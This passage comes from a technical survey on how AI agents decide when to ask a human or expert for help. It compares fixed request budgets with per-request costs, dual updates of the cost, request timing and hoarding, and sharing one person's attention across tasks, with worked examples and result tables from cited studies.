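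The results for CAVEN's final agent imply about 2.5 contacts per episode with new sounds, of which 1.5 produced directions and 1.0 was a correct guess. The same calculation gives about 1.65 sets of directions for AVLEN's agent, which succeeded in 26.2% of episodes. CAVEN's agent succeeded more often with slightly fewer directions, but about 5 of the 16 percentage points between their success rates came from its better system for giving and following directions.

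This schedule charges for the helper's effort, but even a "yes" interrupts the helper. A designer concerned mainly with interruptions would have less reason to exempt correct guesses.

Liu and colleagues also tested limits of one to five requests. As the limit increased, the agent's success rose and then levelled off, while its lead over an agent that asked when uncertain widened.

### A cost that moves towards a target

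An average budget needs neither an allowance nor a rising charge, only the right flat cost. Instead of guessing this cost, a designer can start with any value and correct it after each batch of training episodes:

new cost = old cost + step size × (average requests in the batch − target)

If the result is negative, the cost becomes zero. Researchers call this a dual update because it adjusts the multiplier in the Lagrangian, while ordinary training adjusts the policy. *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem* (2019) describes a simple version for a program that buys information before classifying something. The cost starts at zero, and the program alternates between updating the cost and training the policy.

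In the junction example, an agent facing a cost c between 0 and 1 makes 5 × (1 − c) requests per episode on average. Suppose the target is one request and the step size is 0.05. At a cost of zero, the agent asks five times, which is four too many, so the cost rises by 0.05 × 4 to 0.2. The agent now asks four times, and the cost rises by 0.15 to 0.35. The next update raises it to about 0.46. Each update closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 0.8, the cost at which the agent asks once on average.

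A large step size can make the cost repeatedly overshoot 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, the first update raises the cost from zero to 2, and the agent stops asking altogether. The cost then falls until the agent asks too often again, and the cycle repeats. In real training, the policy also takes time to respond to a new cost, so if the cost changes too quickly, it continues to rise while the agent is still learning to ask less.

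*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) uses the slower kind of update for a controller that decides how much computation a language model uses during a long task. The charge for computation rises when a batch exceeds its budget and falls otherwise, and it changes more slowly than the policy does. The controller first learns from logged runs, with the charge set to the lowest level predicted from those runs to meet the budget. Starting a help-seeking agent the same way might avoid the early period in which it asks constantly or not at all.

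Sometimes the designer can calculate the cost directly. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) considers a program that may consult an expert, such as a doctor, on at most a share β of its cases. The best rule is to consult when the expected gain is above the (1 − β) quantile of all the gains. With one request for every five junctions, β is 20%, and the agent should ask when its gain is in the top fifth, above 0.8. This threshold is the cost that the dual update approaches. The direct calculation works because each case is separate, which isn't true of a navigating agent's requests.

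No published agent seems to have learned when to ask for help during an embodied task through a dual update. *Learning to Ask* considers a Lagrange multiplier for its small language model but rejects it, because learning when to ask and what to ask at the same time can make training unstable. The closest method is the search over per-request costs in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*. That search happens before the final policy is trained, so the cost doesn't have to be adjusted as the policy changes.

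The update can also target how often an agent exceeds its budget, rather than an average. Lamb and colleagues use it this way, with a separate penalty for each budget. In one version, they cap the penalty at 1 point, the reward for success, so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget.

They also compared penalties of different shapes on the same tasks, though the penalties were not for help requests. A penalty that starts only after the budget is exceeded and then grows along an S-shaped curve most often gave the highest success within a given budget. A fixed reward of −1 for exceeding the budget by any amount generally kept agents within their budgets most reliably. Combining a learned penalty for exceeding the budget at all with a penalty that grows with the excess came closest, on average, to the best method at each budget.

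## Whether agents ask early or save their requests

Asking for help early can improve everything an agent does afterwards, but waiting lets it find out more about where it needs help. This tradeoff exists under both a fixed help budget and a per-request cost, though the reasons for waiting differ.

### What favours asking early or late

| Consideration | Favours | Under a help budget | Under a request cost |
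|---|---|---|---|
| An early answer can improve all later steps | Asking early | Applies | Applies |
| Waiting shows where help is most needed | Waiting | Applies, because a request can be used only once | Applies if the agent may turn out not to need help |
| An unused request is worthless at the end | Asking before the end | Applies | Doesn't apply, because the agent keeps the points |
| The episode may end before the agent asks | Asking early | Applies, because the saved request is lost | Has little effect, because the agent hasn't paid yet |

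A robot that takes a wrong turn at the entrance may spend half its episode in the wrong part of the building. It can't recover those steps by getting directions later, whether its requests are limited by a fixed budget or a per-request cost.

With a per-request cost, an agent has a reason to wait because it may never need to ask. DialFRED deducts 0.05 points per question and 0.01 per step. Suppose a wrong turn wastes ten steps but doesn't affect whether the robot finally succeeds. If the robot asks at the entrance, it always loses 0.05 points. If it waits, it loses points only if it gets lost, when the wasted steps and the question together take 0.15. It should therefore ask at the entrance if it is more than one-third likely to get lost.

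With a budget of one request and no charge for using it, the same robot should ask at the entrance even if it is unlikely to get lost. It should wait only if it expects to find a better use for the request later.

Saving a request is also riskier when an episode may end sooner than the agent expects, for example because the robot stops in the wrong place. If the five-junction episode had a one-in-five chance of ending after each junction, an agent with one request should ask at the first junction for any gain above 0.495, instead of 0.742. With a fixed cost of 0.8 per request instead of a limit, the agent's threshold would stay at 0.8.

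### How discounting delays requests

Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor below 1 for every step before it arrives. With a factor of 0.99, a cost of 0.05 points at step 50 counts as 0.05 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.030 points, at the start of the episode. If the agent needs one answer and the timing doesn't affect the result, it scores best by asking as late as possible.

When the agent asks, discounting makes an answer worth less the further away the end of the episode is. Suppose an answer raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, and success earns one point at the end of the episode. If the end is 50 steps away, the answer is worth 0.061 points, which is more than the cost of 0.05. If the end is 100 steps away, it is worth only 0.037. The agent should then ask only in the last 68 steps, even though an earlier answer would be just as useful. Sowietzki and colleagues set the discount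 factor to 1 to avoid this bias.

Discounting also rewards speed, which can make early requests more attractive. Suppose the agent will succeed at step 100 and can ask for help at the start or at step 50. Waiting reduces the discounted cost of the request by 0.020 points. But if asking at the start would bring success six steps sooner, the earlier success would add 0.023 points. The bias towards late requests is therefore strongest when help affects whether the agent succeeds but not how quickly.

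With a fixed help budget and no per-request cost, the agent has no cost to postpone. Discounting then favours asking earlier, because it reduces the value of whatever a saved request might achieve later. A discount factor of 0.99 affects the agent's choices in the same way as a 1% chance that the episode ends after each step. The same discount factor can therefore push an agent towards late requests under a per-request cost and early requests under a budget.

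A designer who wants to keep discounting could subtract the cost of all requests at the end of the episode, when the agent also earns its reward for success. Discounting would then shrink both by the same factor. But the agent would have to work out which earlier decisions had led to the deduction.

### Early requests in the towel-finding robot

Nguyen and colleagues analysed when one of their trained robots asked for help, using a single random seed. It made more than half its requests in the first 20% of steps, or the first five steps of a 25-step episode. It asked less often as the episode went on, and it asked earlier in new buildings than in familiar ones.

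They also tested two simple schedules with the same budget. One robot asked continuously from the start until it had used all its requests. Another asked at steps chosen at random. They measured how often each robot completed its task and how often it ended in the right type of room:

| When the robot asks | Success, familiar buildings | Success, new buildings | Right room, familiar buildings | Right room, new buildings |
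|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.4% | 6.4% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| From the start | 40.3% | 20.0% | 59.6% | 30.2% |
| At random | 43.0% | 25.1% | 54.6% | 33.7% |
| Learned timing | 52.1% | 34.5% | 64.8% | 44.5% |

A robot that used all its requests immediately succeeded less often than one that asked at random times. The robot that learned when to ask also asked early, but it could save a request if it wasn't confused yet.

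In familiar buildings, however, the robot that asked from the start found the right room more often than the one that asked at random. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it had already learned part of the route. Even if it had never had to find an armchair in the living room, it might have gone there for other objects. Help with the first few moves was therefore crucial, because it could put the robot on a route it had learned and could follow with little further help.

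The same robot was less successful at finding the object once it reached the room. In familiar buildings, it found the object 19 percentage points less often than it found the right room, compared with a gap of 12 points for the robot that asked at random. It had probably run out of requests before the last part of the search, where remembering the route was less useful.

Timing may not explain all of the difference between the two schedules. If the robot asks at steps 1 and 2 and each answer covers four steps, the answers overlap and cover only five steps in total. Two requests at random steps in a 20-step episode cover about 6.8 steps on average. A fairer test of early help would have the robot finish each set of directions before asking again. Nguyen and colleagues also used each schedule in both training and testing, so the robots had practised navigating under different conditions.

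The learned timing doesn't show what a budget alone would produce either, because the robot copied a handwritten teacher that mostly asked when the robot was confused, regardless of how many requests were left. Such a rule naturally leads to early requests. For example, a robot that tries to ask at a random 30% of steps, with two requests available in a 20-step episode, makes 56% of its requests in the first four steps just because it soon runs out.

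This could also explain why the robot asked earlier in new buildings. If it was confused more often there, it would have used up its requests sooner. To find out how a budget affects timing, researchers would have to train the robot on its success, tell it how many requests it had left, and compare several budgets.

### Early advice during training

Researchers have studied timing in more detail for advice during training. In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the teacher decided when to use the budget, which covered the whole of the student's training and not a single episode. They compared four strategies:

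- **Early advising:** the teacher gives advice in every situation until the budget runs out.
- **Importance advising:** it gives advice only when the choice of move matters enough.
- **Mistake correcting:** the student announces its move, and the teacher corrects important mistakes.
- **Predictive advising:** the teacher predicts the student's move and gives advice if it expects an important mistake.

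The teacher measures the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total future reward after move a, and the maximum and minimum are over the available moves. If every move leads to the same score, the importance is zero. If the best move is worth 300 points more than the worst, it is 300.

Torrey and Taylor tested two kinds of student in Pac-Man, with a teacher that could give advice 1,000 times. Without advice, a student using 16 simple features of the game could reach about 2,600 points per game, and one using seven carefully designed features could reach about 3,800. Early advising greatly sped up learning for the student with 16 features but had no significant effect on the student with seven. When teacher and student used the same features and learning algorithm, importance advising was slightly but significantly better than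 early advising for both kinds of student, and correcting mistakes was better still.

Saving advice for important situations didn't always work better than giving it early. When the teacher and student used different learning algorithms, importance advising beat early advising in only one of the two pairings. The comparison also favoured importance advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and student and reported the best. Early advising is the same method with a threshold of zero, so it had no setting to tune.

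How long the teacher should save its advice depended on the student. For students with 16 features, the best teachers gave most of their advice in the first ten games. When both teacher and student used seven features, the best teachers spread their advice over 20 games with importance advising, 60 with predictive advising and 100 with mistake correcting.

Torrey and Taylor repeated the experiments in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The budget was 100 pieces of advice. Differences were smaller, perhaps because no single move could win or lose an episode, but in one test importance advising significantly improved learning while early advising didn't.

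Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, let the student decide when to ask. Their students trained for 1.5 million steps on simplified versions of five Atari games and could ask 50,000 times. One asked at every step from the start, and another asked at random, on about half of steps, until it had used its budget. A third used their new method, which makes a request less likely if the student has already had advice in similar situations. The final scores were:

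| Game | No advice | Every step from the start | At random | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 11.3 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Breakout | 54.1 | 59.8 | 86.8 | 97.2 |
| Freeway | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| Seaquest | 5.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 43.2 |
| Space Invaders | 124.5 | 127.5 | 126.7 | 126.1 |

Asking at every step was clearly better than random timing in Asterix and clearly worse in Breakout. But if the student that asked at random did so on half of steps, it still used up its budget after about 100,000 steps, or 7% of training. The results therefore compare continuous advice with interrupted advice more than early advice with late advice.

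Ilhan and colleagues suggest that a student in Asterix needs to follow the teacher for many moves in a row. In Breakout, the student often waits for the ball to return, and it may learn more from trying its own moves than from repeated advice to stay still. Their 2021 paper, *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for providing advice at the start of training. Early examples that contain rewards make the student's later estimates more stable, and following the teacher consistently can bring the student to critical situations it would rarely reach alone.

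Too much early advice can be harmful. In a small maze where training lasted 100,000 steps, a budget of 5,000 requests worked well for the student that asked from the start. With a budget of 50,000, its performance collapsed because it spent half its training following the teacher and got too little practice making its own decisions.

Ilhan and colleagues also tested a late-arriving teacher by having students in the maze train alone for 25,000 steps before they could ask for help. Students that asked only when they were uncertain, or when a situation was new to them, did not benefit from the teacher, because they had become confident in a poor policy and no longer recognised that they needed advice.

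These experiments support asking early when advice improves the policy itself, but asking early may not have the same benefit for a finished policy that asks for directions during a task. Ilhan and colleagues note that none of the methods they tested accounts for how many requests the student will have, so the experiments can't show whether a student would learn to save requests for later.

### Late requests and hoarding

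Hoarding means ending an episode with unused requests that would have improved the result. Unused requests alone aren't evidence of hoarding, because an agent may not have needed them.

Sowietzki and colleagues provide some recent evidence from language models. In one of their comparisons, the language model that coordinated the work decided for itself when to consult a stronger model. It could do so four times per task, but it averaged only 0.41 consultations on SWE-bench Verified, 0.61 on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 on τ²-bench. Between 64% and 77% of these came in the final third of the task. The table compares its success with that of other schedules:

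| When the model consults | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Once, at the first opportunity | 24.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% |
| At every opportunity, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| When the coordinating model chooses | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
| When the learned controller chooses | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |

The coordinating model probably left useful consultations unused, at least on SWE-bench, where the learned controller consulted 2.78 times per task and succeeded much more often. This looks like hoarding by the definition above. But Sowietzki and colleagues don't report telling the coordinating model how many consultations it had left, so it may not have been saving them and may instead have noticed problems only late in the task.

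Asking late wasn't necessarily a mistake. On SWE-bench, the learned controller made 53.5% of its consultations just before the model submitted its work, when the stronger model could review the finished solution. A model that consulted at every opportunity often had no consultations left by then. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised its limit from four to ten, its success rate rose from 34.0% to 54.7%. Some of this gain may have come from the extra advice rather than its timing.

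On τ²-bench, only 7% of the learned controller's consultations came in the final third of the task. Most came in the middle, after the first three decision points. The best timing therefore varies between tasks, even with the same models and limit.

The agent also has less opportunity to act on late advice. On SWE-bench, the cheaper model ignored advice most often just before submission, in 36–40% of cases. Sowietzki and colleagues allow one more round of revision at that point if the stronger model finds that the work is off track. Without this extra round, a consultation saved for the end would probably have been less useful.

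The claim that agents hoard requests is currently based more on theory than on measurement. An agent that expects a longer episode than it gets may finish with requests left, as in the five-junction example when the episode ended after the third junction. Early in training, however, an agent is more likely to ask too soon.

Counting unused requests would miss some of the waste. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule about spare requests, for example, a robot may use up its budget by making its last two requests in its last two steps, when the answers are of little use.

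A better test would replay failed episodes from an earlier point and make the agent use one of its remaining requests there. If it then succeeded more often than in replays without the extra request, it had kept a request it should have used. Researchers could also change only the number of requests the agent is told it has left, and check whether it asks more readily when that number is higher. This would distinguish an agent that is saving requests from one that doesn't recognise when it needs help.

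## Budgets and costs compared on the same tasks

No published study seems to have trained two otherwise identical agents, one with a hard cap on requests and one with a per-request cost, and tested them on the same tasks. The closest comparisons also differ in other ways, such as how the agent learns or how it judges whether a request is worth making.

### A threshold on uncertainty and a penalty per call

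*Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of simulated robot that can call an expert to choose their next move. One kind trains with the expert and is penalized for each call. The other, called HULA, trains without the expert and can call for help only afterwards.

During training, HULA learns to predict its return (the total reward from the current state onwards) and how much that return varies. After training, it calls the expert whenever the estimated variance reaches a threshold the designer chose.

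This takes only one addition to Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q of the average return after each action. HULA also keeps an estimate M of the average squared return, and the variance is M − Q². After each step, the program moves M towards

r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′

where r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and Q′ and M′ are the estimates for the next state and action. The expression is the average square of r plus the discounted later return. (The paper prints the middle term without r, probably by mistake.)

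Variance measures how uncertain the outcome is, not how much help would improve it. Suppose success earns one point and failure earns nothing. A robot with a 90% chance of success and one with a 10% chance both have a variance of 0.09, but help that guaranteed success would add 0.1 points for the first and 0.9 for the second. A robot that is certain to fail has a variance of zero, so it never calls for help.

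Each robot had to reach a goal in a small grid world. In two of the worlds, the robot knew its exact position, but the floor was slippery, so it made its intended move with probability 0.45 and otherwise moved in a random direction. The expert always chose the best move, and that move never slipped. One of these worlds had traps to avoid, and the other had a shortcut between traps that was worth taking with the expert's help. Entering a trap ended the episode. In a third world, the robot saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it, so it could not tell some places apart, while the expert saw the whole grid.

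Singi and colleagues trained a separate robot for each size of penalty. To vary HULA's number of calls, they only had to change its threshold. They left the penalty out of the test scores, so the comparison is of task reward at the same number of calls:

| World | Task reward at the same number of calls | HULA's 5 most uncertain states that were correct | HULA's 10 most uncertain states that were correct |
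|---|---|---|---|
| Traps | About equal | 80% | 80% |
| Shortcut | Penalty-trained robot better | 20% | 60% |
| Limited view | HULA better with more than two and up to eight calls, then about equal | 80% | 70% |

In the shortcut world, the penalty-trained robot moved towards states where it would call the expert. HULA had learned its route without help, so it avoided the risky states even though the expert could have guided it through them. An agent can ask at sensible moments and still do worse if it chose its route as if no help would come. HULA's estimates were also worst in this world, which may explain part of the difference.

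The penalty-trained robot was less flexible in this world. None of the penalties produced a policy with two calls, while HULA performed reasonably well over the whole range of calls.

HULA had no cap either. The paper refers to a budget of calls, but the number of calls depends on the threshold and on where the robot goes. A robot that kept returning to uncertain states would keep calling. The threshold also stays the same after each call, so the experiment can't show whether a robot would become more selective with its last request.

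HULA's clearest advantage is in training, because it needs no expert calls and its threshold can be changed without retraining. Each penalty-trained robot made about 70,000 expert calls while learning in a fully observable world. If each call took a person five seconds, that would take about 97 hours, and trying ten penalties would take ten times as long.

### A cap, a prompt and a gate

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (October 2026), a study that capped language models' questions in customer service, Zhang and colleagues also tested the same models with looser limits. The 382 test tasks covered retail, airline and telecoms support and online shopping. Another language model played the customer and gave details only when asked. Eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Grok-4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, attempted each task three times under each limit.

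Some agents could ask freely, and others were told to ask sparingly. A third group had a value-of-information gate, which let a question through only if the answer seemed likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty enough. The caps allowed one, two or three messages, not counting identity checks and confirmations that company policy required.

The table gives averages over the four kinds of task. Task scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column divides the gain over an agent that never asks by the number of questions:

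| Limit | Questions per session | Task score | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 0 | 35.4 | – |
| Cap of one | 0.84 | 42.3 | 8.2 |
| Cap of two | 1.45 | 45.4 | 6.9 |
| Cap of three | 1.90 | 46.6 | 5.9 |
| Instruction to ask sparingly | 2.43 | 47.0 | 4.8 |
| Value-of-information gate | 2.91 | 47.4 | 4.1 |
| No limit | 2.84 | 49.4 | 4.9 |

Capped agents appear to keep a large share of the score partly because they would have scored 35.4 without asking for help. Agents capped at one request kept 49% of the 14 points that asking added, those capped at two kept 71%, and those capped at three kept 80%.

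The gain per question was larger under a tighter cap. Chi and colleagues' navigation agent and Sowietzki and colleagues' consulting model showed no such clear improvement when the cost per request rose. The larger gain doesn't show that the capped models chose their questions more carefully, because a cap allows the first questions and blocks later ones. If the first questions are the most useful, the gain per question rises anyway.

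The models also asked several questions in one message more often, in 64% of messages with a cap of one compared with 52% with no limit. Even so, the number of individual questions fell from 5.39 to 1.74 per session. The exempt requests affect the result more. Agents made about 3.7 of these per session under the caps, and if they are counted, a cap of one reduces user burden by 38% instead of 73%.

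A cap can even lead a model to ask more. In the shopping tasks, a cap of three raised the burden on the user by 10%. Refusals can't have caused this increase, so Zhang and colleagues attribute it to stating the limit in the prompt. With no limit, Llama-4-Maverick asked only 0.22 questions per shopping session. With a stated cap of three, it asked 0.36 more and scored 3.3 points higher, possibly because the stated limit implied that questions were allowed.

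#### Why the gate did badly

Of these limits, the gate is the most like a request cost, because it compares each question with a fixed threshold. The model lists up to five interpretations of what the customer wants and gives each a probability. It then proposes up to four questions, predicts the replies and works out how each reply would change the probabilities. The gate allows the best question if it is expected to raise the probability of the leading interpretation by more than 0.27.

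For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 each to a refund and an exchange. An answer that settled the matter would raise the leading probability to 1, an increase of 0.5, so the question would pass the gate. If the model had already assigned 0.8 to a refund, the increase would be only 0.2, and the gate would block the question. The rule does not account for how much a wrong guess would harm the customer.

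In its first version, the gate exempted confirmations and suggestions, and in the support tasks it delivered any question that it still rejected after two revisions. It therefore hardly limited asking. Zhang and colleagues later enforced it on every optional question for three GPT models, with higher thresholds:

| Limit, three GPT models | Questions per session | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.12 | 58.9 |
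| Enforced gate, threshold 0.50 | 1.73 | 51.0 |
| Enforced gate, threshold 0.65 | 0.44 | 44.8 |
| Cap of one | 0.94 | 50.9 |
| Cap of two | 1.63 | 54.5 |
| Cap of three | 2.14 | 56.2 |

Agents with a cap of two did better than agents with a gate threshold of 0.50, although the gated agents asked slightly more questions. Agents under the enforced gate attempted each task once and capped agents attempted it three times, but the difference in scores is too large to be due to chance alone. At an equal burden on the user, the gated agents scored 4.2 points lower than the capped agents at the first threshold and 3.0 points lower at the second.

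This is weak evidence against thresholds in general, because the gate relied on poor estimates of each question's value. In a check of the original version, the model's estimates did not correlate with a separate judge's ratings of the questions that passed the gate. Perfect estimates would probably have given a very different result.

#### The contribution of memory

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that combines a cap with memory. Before sending a question, the model checks it against a record of the customer's replies and its own findings. It can then send the question, rewrite it or drop it.

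Most of the reduction in questions came from the cap. On average, across caps of one to three, the cap alone reduced questions from 2.84 to 1.39 per session and lowered the score from 49.4 to 44.7. Adding the memory method reduced questions further, to 1.24, and lowered the score to 43.9. When the burden on the user was equal, the method made no clear difference to the score, but a separate judge rated the questions as more valuable.

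At an equal burden, agents with memory scored 0.9 points more than agents that reviewed their questions without it. A model can't identify a redundant question if it no longer has access to the customer's earlier answer.

In the shopping tasks, the review dropped too many questions because it treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. A list of available waist sizes, for example, doesn't show which size the shopper wants. Zhang and colleagues then required a specific reason for dropping a question and ruled out dropping a useful one just to save budget. For three GPT models, questions rose from 1.07 to 1.27 per session and the score rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

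This counts as hoarding, although the main cause seems to have been a mistake about what the agents already knew rather than a plan to save requests for later.

### One person shared by several tasks

A cap on each task gives every task the same allowance, even if one needs it much more than another. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. The table gives the points gained over never asking, averaged over the eight models:

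| Task | Cap of one | Cap of two | Cap of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail support | 7.6 | 12.1 | 16.4 |
| Airline support | 2.1 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Telecoms support | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Shopping | 15.3 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

Suppose one person has a task of each of the four kinds and allows two questions per task. The tasks gain 39.9 points in total. Allowing three questions in retail and one in shopping instead would raise the total to 42.9 points, with the same eight questions permitted. The burden would rise by about 5%, because agents use more of their allowance in retail.

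Using the same per-request cost for every task produces this division without a separate decision for each one. If each additional permitted question must gain at least two points, retail gets three questions, airline and telecoms get two each, and shopping gets one. This calculation uses results that a designer wouldn't have in advance, and the small differences in shopping may be due to chance.

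The same applies to models that differ in how well they ask. In telecoms support with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When three points were deducted per unit of user burden, three of the eight models did best with a cap of two or three questions, and the other five with a cap of one.

#### When questions have to wait

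Tasks that run at the same time also compete for the person's time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues model this with a group of tasks that each lack one piece of information. Each agent can search for it in existing records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. In every period, the person is available with a fixed probability and can answer at most one question. This limits how fast the person can answer, but not the total number of questions.

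Each unfinished task adds a delay cost each period, and urgent tasks add more. Searches, notifications and answers also have costs. The aim is to finish all the tasks at the lowest total cost.

Calculating the best plan for many tasks at once takes too long, so Wang and colleagues build an approximation from smaller problems:

1. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each task if it had the person to itself.
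2. Calculate the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks if they shared the person.
3. Subtract the two separate costs from the cost of the pair. The difference is what sharing costs those two tasks.
4. Add up the separate costs and the differences for all pairs to estimate the future cost of any situation.
5. In each period, choose the searches, questions and answers with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

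They call the difference in step 3 the pairwise price of shared attention. Like a shadow price, it measures how much using the helper now takes away from later uses, but here the loss falls on another task.

One of their settings shows how this price changes a decision. The person is available in a quarter of periods, so an answer takes four periods on average. Each period of delay costs 1 and each answer costs 0.5. A search costs 1.5 and has a 24% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. Suppose an agent has sent its question, has no other work left and finds the person away. A successful search would save it 4 in delay and 0.5 for the answer, so searching saves 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 on average. This is less than the search costs, so the agent should wait.

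Now suppose a second task is waiting, and only the person can supply its missing information. If the first agent finds its own answer, the second task also waits four fewer periods. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, which is more than it costs.

Wang and colleagues compared their policy with one that makes the same calculations but ignores the effect on other tasks. They also tested three simple rules. The results cover 864 artificial groups of three or four tasks:

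| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Largest cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise prices | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Each task considered separately | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from weighing whether to search or ask. The policy that considers each task separately already does this. Adding a price for asking the shared person reduced that policy's cost by only 1.1% on average in these small groups. In a separate simulation, the saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

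In a further test, groups of four language-model agents handled purchases for a scripted manager. Each agent had to find the cheapest supplier that met a delivery deadline it didn't know. When the manager was often away and searches were expensive, agents that ignored one another asked all four questions and never searched. Agents using pairwise prices asked 3.0 questions and made 3.6 searches on average, which lowered the total cost by 11.2%. The saving varied widely across only ten groups, but it was similar to the 9.4% the model predicted. When searches were expensive but the manager was always available, agents made the same decisions under both policies.

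A budget of one question per task would not have helped here, because each agent had only one thing to ask. All four could stay within budget and still make one another wait. A budget of zero would be worse, because an agent whose information wasn't in the records could never finish. The best choice is to let some agents search while others ask, and to adjust this split as searches succeed or fail. A penalty for using the person's time can do this, although Wang and colleagues did not test a per-task budget for comparison.

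A single fixed cost per request wouldn't always be right either, because the value of the person's time depends on which tasks are waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the person is always available. A search has a 75% chance of finding the answer to task A, which is urgent, and a 10% chance for task B, which is less urgent. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's search will probably succeed and the person can then help with the third task sooner.

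No priority score based on each task alone can give the right order in both cases. But such reversals were rare. Among 3,942 random groups of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0% and changed the best decision in 0.8%.

### The limit, the training and the estimate

An agent's results under a limit also depend on its training and on how well it can judge the value of a request. These comparisons mostly vary several of the three together:

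| Agent | Limit | Training | Basis for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HULA | Threshold chosen after training | Without the expert | Estimated variance of the return |
| Penalty-trained robot | Cost per call | With the expert | Learned value of calling |
| Capped language model | Hard cap per session | None for the limit | The model's own judgement |
| Gated language model | Fixed threshold | None for the limit | Estimated gain in certainty |
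| Pairwise-price policy | One answer per period, plus costs | None, because the policy is calculated | Known probabilities and costs |

In the shortcut world, the penalty-trained robot may have done better because it was penalised for each call, because it had practised with the expert, or because HULA's variance estimates were poor. To isolate the effect of the limit, researchers could train both robots with the expert, give one a hard cap and its remaining budget as an input, and penalise the other's calls enough that both make the same number on average.

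Zhang and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the estimate. They added the gate, with its original threshold of 0.27, to the capped GPT models and changed nothing else. The agents asked almost as many questions as before, but their average score fell by 4.5 points, so using a poor estimate to choose questions was worse than leaving the choice to the model. A poor estimate could also make any limit that relies on it look worse than a simple cap.

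A better policy can lose its advantage if its estimates are wrong. Wang and colleagues assume that agents know how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. When they gave the policy with pairwise prices an availability estimate that was 0.2 too low, its average cost rose from 0.10% to 0.74% above the minimum. With the same error, the policy that considered each task separately was only 0.53% above the minimum. That policy normally asks too often, and the low estimate partly corrected this.

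## When the budget or cost at test time differs from training

A family may let its robot ask three questions during the day but none at night, and a company may decide that an employee's time is worth twice as much as before. A trained agent can't adjust to such a change unless its inputs reveal it, because the budget or cost shapes the policy through refusals and lost points during training, and the policy is fixed afterward.

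### What the old policy does under a new limit

The five-junction example shows how much an agent can lose. In each row below, the agent learned the best rule for its original limit and still follows that rule. Where requests have a cost, the results are averages after subtracting that cost.

| What changes | What the agent does | Its average result | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget rises from one to two | Waits too long before its first request | 1.33 | 1.41 |
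| Budget falls from five to one | Asks at the first junction | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Cost falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | Asks once on average instead of three times | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Asks three times on average instead of once | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| All gains double, with a budget of one | Asks too early | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| All gains double, with a cost of 0.8 | Asks three times on average, which is now right | 1.8 | 1.8 |

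An agent trained with one request learns to wait for a good opportunity to use it. When given two requests at test time, it waits just as long before making the first, and in 16% of episodes it has one left over at the end. An agent trained with five requests for five junctions never had a reason to save any, so when given only one, it asks at the first junction.

An agent trained with a per-request cost keeps acting on that cost when it changes at test time. For example, an agent trained at 0.4 points per request asks whenever help would gain more than 0.4 points. If it makes three requests per episode that together gain 2.1 points, and each request now costs 0.8 points, the requests cost 2.4 points in total and the agent loses 0.3 points by asking.

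Harder tasks often make help more valuable, as in the last two rows. The agent with a cost of 0.8 still follows the right rule, but its helper has three times as much work. Chi and colleagues' navigation agent also asked more questions in new buildings at the same penalty, though the increase was smaller. With a budget of one, the helper's work can't increase, but the agent's thresholds are now too low. It asks at the first junction in 63% of episodes instead of 26%, and then has no request left when help would be worth more.

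The table does not cover the case where no helper is available at test time. An agent that always had help during training may lack the skills to finish alone, and it may waste steps on requests that nobody answers.

### Separate policies and movable thresholds

A designer can train a separate policy for each budget or cost and switch between them, as Ramrakhya and colleagues did for their four question allowances. In *Ask4Help*, Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) object to this for household robots because training time grows with the number of settings, the policies learn nothing from one another, and users can choose only among the trained settings.

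The time needed to train a separate policy for each setting may be acceptable if there are only a few settings. At the speed that Singh and colleagues report, training one of their navigation help policies takes about seven hours, so training thirty would take nearly nine days on the same machine. Language models take longer: Sun and colleagues report 304–336 GPU-hours for one training run of a search agent, whether it learns a single budget or several. Five separate policies would need at least 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 328 for the single policy that covers all five budgets. This comparison somewhat overstates the shared policy's advantage, because an agent trained for one budget still works at others, though less well.

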